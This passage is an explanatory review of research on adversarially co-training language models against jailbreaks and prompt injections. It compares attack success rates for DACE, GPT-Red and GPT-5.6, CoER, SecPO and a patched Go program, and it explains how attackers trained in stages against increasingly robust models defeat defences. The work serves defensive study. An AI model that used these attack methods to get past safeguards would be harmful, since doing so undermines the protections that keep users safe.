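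An attack method held out of training can still use strategies the defender has already faced. Yu and colleagues themselves point out that PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo combine strategies much as DACE's attacker did late in training.

X-Teaming is less like the training attacks because it spreads a request over several turns, whereas DACE trained only on single prompts. With ten strategies per request, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of 158 requests before co-training, 79.1% after DACE, 85.4% after MAGIC and 89.9% after Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues, who built Self-RedTeam, reported a fall from 88% to 80%, but they used a different protocol, so their 80% isn't comparable with DACE's 79.1%. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Self-RedTeam hardly changed how often a single strategy worked (50.7% before training and 50.4% after), while DACE reduced it to 37.5%.

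The exploitability of DACE's 7-billion-parameter defender is therefore at least 79% against an attacker who can hold a conversation and try ten approaches. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that single-turn training narrows this gap but does not close it.

### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that helped to train it

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which had trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, on prompt injections:

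| Test | Kind of injection | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Indirect | The more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks | Between 50% and 89% robust |
| Red-teaming exercise | Indirect | New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | ASR below 4% |
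| Human attacks | Indirect | Attacks that people wrote for that competition | No genuine successes |
| Imitated reasoning | Direct | New attacks by GPT-Red that imitate the defender's own reasoning | 95.9% robust, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

At the low end of the first row, close to half the attacks in some test sets still worked. These sets were deliberately hard because the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks went into training and the stronger half into the test. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous cases and scoring errors prevent any model from scoring perfectly on some tests.

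A bigger problem is that GPT-Red supplied most of the test attacks as well as the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 faced new scenarios and wording from an attacker whose methods it had already trained against. The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is the clearest example. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, an early version discovered this class of attack, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for months. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to block a class of attack that once nearly always worked, but it isn't evidence about classes that GPT-Red never found. GPT-5.1 is also several releases older than GPT-5.6, so other changes in training may have contributed to the jump.

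The human attacks came from outside, but they were a fixed set that nobody revised after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. They were also weaker than GPT-Red's attacks. In the replicated competition, people found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red found one in 84%. Fixed attacks also no longer separate OpenAI's recent models very well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 already scored 100% on one set of known injections, which arrive through connected apps such as email.

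The ASR below 4% also needs care because it is an average over attempts, which OpenAI calculates by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports averages of 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the model's three versions, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries at 3.77% would succeed at least once about 32% of the time. So we can't compare this figure directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which counts a scenario as broken if any attack on it worked. For direct injections, the average was much lower, at 0.05% for Sol.

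The gains on injections did not visibly carry over to jailbreaks. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that target OpenAI's content policy, and OpenAI found Sol about as robust to multi-turn jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. The company calls these results directional and expects them to change as the test improves. It also tested the model without the classifiers that block harmful answers in production.

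### Training a new attacker against CoER's frozen defender

In a harder test of CoER, Zhang and colleagues froze the defender after co-training it against indirect injections and fine-tuning it, then continued training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successful attacks), and then fell to between 0.19% and 0.35%.

Another test gave attackers more tries. Four stored attackers each made two attempts on the same 1,187 cases. The first attempt succeeded in 3 cases (0.25%), and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 59 (4.97%). The other seven must therefore have averaged at least eight successes each, so the first was unusually weak and 0.25% understates even the single-attempt risk. Still, 4.97% is low. A defender that had neither co-trained nor learned from examples with the stored attackers let through 23% over the same eight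 attempts.

All these attackers came from the same base model and the same co-training run as the ones the defender had trained with. Zhang and colleagues did one test with an outsider, on a benchmark called AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could revise each one once:

| Defender | ASR with CoER's own attacker | ASR with GPT-5.4 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.31% | 37.4% |
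| After co-training | 25.78% | 15.8% |
| After co-training and fine-tuning | 0.22% | 14.1% |

Co-training more than halved GPT-5.4's success, a better result than it achieved against CoER's own attacker. The fine-tuning that nearly eliminated that attacker's successes stopped only 16 more of GPT-5.4's 949 attacks, a difference that chance could explain. AgentLAB's attack goals were also of types the defender had not trained on, so the goals changed between the columns as well as the attacker. Even so, the 0.22% rate clearly doesn't describe how the defender will do against attackers in general. The fine-tuning did help the agent finish its work, since it completed the task and resisted the attack in 77.1% of cases, up from 70.4%.

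Zhang and colleagues also ran their injection tests on defenders that other teams had co-trained against jailbreaks. One from Lifelong Safety Alignment had an ASR of only 2.36%, but it completed just 7.64% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it. Its low ASR is weak evidence that robustness transfers from jailbreaks to injections, because an agent that can hardly use its tools will seldom manage to carry out an attacker's instructions either.

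### When a new attacker scores zero

The attacker that kept training against CoER's frozen defender may have done badly because it had so few successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. They trained an attacker with 4 billion parameters to write indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. When they trained it directly against either model, it failed in all 560 test cases, even with ten tries at each. It also scored zero when they used a second training method that added an undefended model as an easier target.

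Under the group-based update, an attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker in stages, on a series of increasingly robust models. Before each new stage they froze the attacker and checked that it sometimes succeeded against the next model. Everything else about the training stayed the same:

| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Tested on | ASR with one try | ASR with ten tries |
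|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Luna's exploitability with ten tries is at least 93.8%, but a developer who stopped after the direct runs would have reported that a fresh attacker had no success against it. Training the attacker on an easy target first is not enough to expose this weakness either, because an attacker that learned to beat GPT-4o-mini still found almost nothing that worked on Luna.

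The attacker's training tasks came from one of the benchmark's three domains, which supplies about a third of the test cases, so it had some advantage there. But it also did well in the other two, succeeding within ten tries in 97.0% and 87.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% and 31.7% against Terra. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark where a standard fixed attack never worked on either model, the attackers trained for Luna and Terra had success rates of 72.5% and 29.9%, respectively.

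These rates are far above the ones OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. Luna let through 2.94% of GPT-Red's attempts and 69.6% of the staged attacker's. Both rates are per attempt, so the different number of tries doesn't explain the gap. The tasks and scoring also differed, and nobody has run both attackers on the same cases. The most notable difference between the attackers is that the staged attacker's weights changed in response to Luna itself, while GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, though it can revise a draft after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds. Luna had also probably trained on GPT-Red's attacks, though OpenAI describes that training for GPT-5.6 as a whole, not for each version. GPT-Red succeeded slightly less often against Luna than against Terra, while the staged attacker succeeded much more often against Luna.

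The staged attacker also worked against models other than GPT-5.6. With no further training, it succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, and in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases against five models from other developers. Yin and colleagues then trained it further against one of these five, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and its success rate against that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker also reached 73.9% against the next release, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections.

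CoER's frozen defender has not been tested against anything like this. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues kept training had trained against weaker defenders during co-training, but it then went straight from defenders that let through about a quarter of attacks to one that blocked nearly all of them, and it started with only a handful of successes. Zhang and colleagues could easily run the test in stages, because they already have two comparison defenders, with ASRs of 9.01% and 5.98%, that could serve as intermediate targets. Any developer who saves defender checkpoints during co-training could use them the same way.

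### Defences that nobody co-trained

Much of the pessimism about defences against jailbreaks and injections comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one and using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

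None of the 12 defences was a model trained against a language-model attacker that was also learning. Some defences only changed the prompt, some filtered inputs, and others trained the model on attacks prepared in advance. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, came closest to co-training. Its developers alternated between searching for injections that evade the detector and training the detector to catch them. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a low ASR on fixed attacks, but it provides little direct evidence about co-trained defenders, which might have done better because they train on attacks that adapt to them.

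One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions using simple, ready-made attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair it with adversarial training. At each training step, a second language model proposes eight injections per round for 30 rounds, revising them based on the current defender's responses. The defender then trains on the best of the 240 injections. The attacking model is only prompted, never trained, and starts its search afresh at each step, so this is not co-training. Chen and colleagues judged training an attacker alongside the defender almost infeasible outside the large AI companies. Their own run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

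They also changed the loss. Like AdvGame's defender, Meta-SecAlign learns from a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ while a term in the loss ties it to a fixed reference copy. The reference copy is the undefended model, which tends to obey injections, so staying close to it on an injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$ works against the defence. SecPO instead takes the reference copy's probabilities on $x_{\text{clean}}$, the same input with the injection removed:

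$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

Without the injection, the reference copy would almost never give the answer the attacker wants. The loss therefore becomes small only when the defender is very unlikely to give that answer, even with the injection present.

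Chen and colleagues tested the result with a genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with TAP, and with a fresh attacker that they trained by reinforcement learning against each defender. These are the ASRs for indirect injections in instruction-following tasks:

| Attacker | Tries | Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B, SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
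| Genetic search | 800 | 89.1% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 800 | 84.6% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Fresh attacker | 10 | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

In the AgentDojo agent tests, the genetic search succeeded 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO, again with 800 tries. There were only 80 cases, so 8.8% is seven successes. The models' scores in science, mathematics and instruction following hardly changed, so SecPO's lower ASR doesn't come from a less capable model.

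Holding an attacker with 800 tries to about 13% success is a much stronger result than a similar figure for one try. It also shows that a defender can resist unfamiliar adaptive attackers without having trained against an attacker that learns. Chen and colleagues trained the larger model without a live search, using a fixed collection of injections saved from the smaller model's run, and it did about as well. Fixed collections may have failed in the past partly because the attacks in them were weak.

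The fresh attacker's low scores are less reassuring. It used the same algorithm and started from the same 4-billion-parameter model as the attacker that, without staged training, scored zero against GPT-5.6. It also did worse against SecPO's defenders than the two search methods, although it had only ten tries and they had 800. Yin and colleagues did not test their staged attacker on SecPO, but they did test it on SecOPD, another defence against adaptive injections from some of the same researchers, which also starts from Qwen3.6-27B. Without ever having trained against SecOPD, the attacker succeeded within ten tries in 87.1% of cases.

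### Nine rounds of patching a Go program

No published language-model study combines many rounds of attack and patching with a thorough search by new attackers afterwards. The closest precedent is from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human, but in earlier work an attacker trained against it won more than 97% of their games. The attacker was poor at Go in general, but it won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until the group could no longer be saved.

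Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this. For each one they trained new attackers against the finished program:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions built to resemble the known attack, as KataGo's developers had done | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining the program against it | 81% |
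| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The nine rounds closely resemble co-training in turns. They protected the program against attackers it had already met, so tests with those attackers would have made it look much safer than it was. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring. The program had learned to handle particular versions of the trick without learning to judge ring-shaped groups correctly in general.

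Some of the same researchers later studied language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes against automated attacks, mostly on text-classification tasks. Attackers that used more computation succeeded more often, even against models trained on attacks. At every size tested, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did, but the trends suggested that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models.

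GPT-5.6 Luna and the patched KataGo both did well against the attackers that had supplied their training, which rarely succeeded, but new attackers trained directly against them succeeded most of the time. The repeated variations on the ring also suggest that counting blocked attacks can overstate robustness. A defender can block thousands of role-play jailbreaks and remain vulnerable to the next one if what it learned is specific to the ones it saw.

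Go should otherwise be easier to defend than a language model. The board has only 361 points, and the rules decide who won, so neither side can benefit from a judge's mistakes. A language model has to handle any text, and its training depends on a judge that is sometimes wrong. The Go attackers had one unusual advantage, though, because they could run KataGo's own network to predict its replies when choosing their moves. People who attack a commercial model usually see only its answers, and the company can watch for repeated attempts and block the account.

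A language model can also decline to do what an attacker asks, whereas KataGo has to find a good move in every position, however strange. A chatbot can refuse a request it finds suspicious, and an agent can ignore instructions in a web page and carry on with its task. A safe response therefore exists for every harmful prompt, and the defender doesn't need to out-think the attacker to give it. But the defender does need to recognise which prompts need that response, without refusing harmless requests, and a new attacker will look for cases where it gets this wrong.
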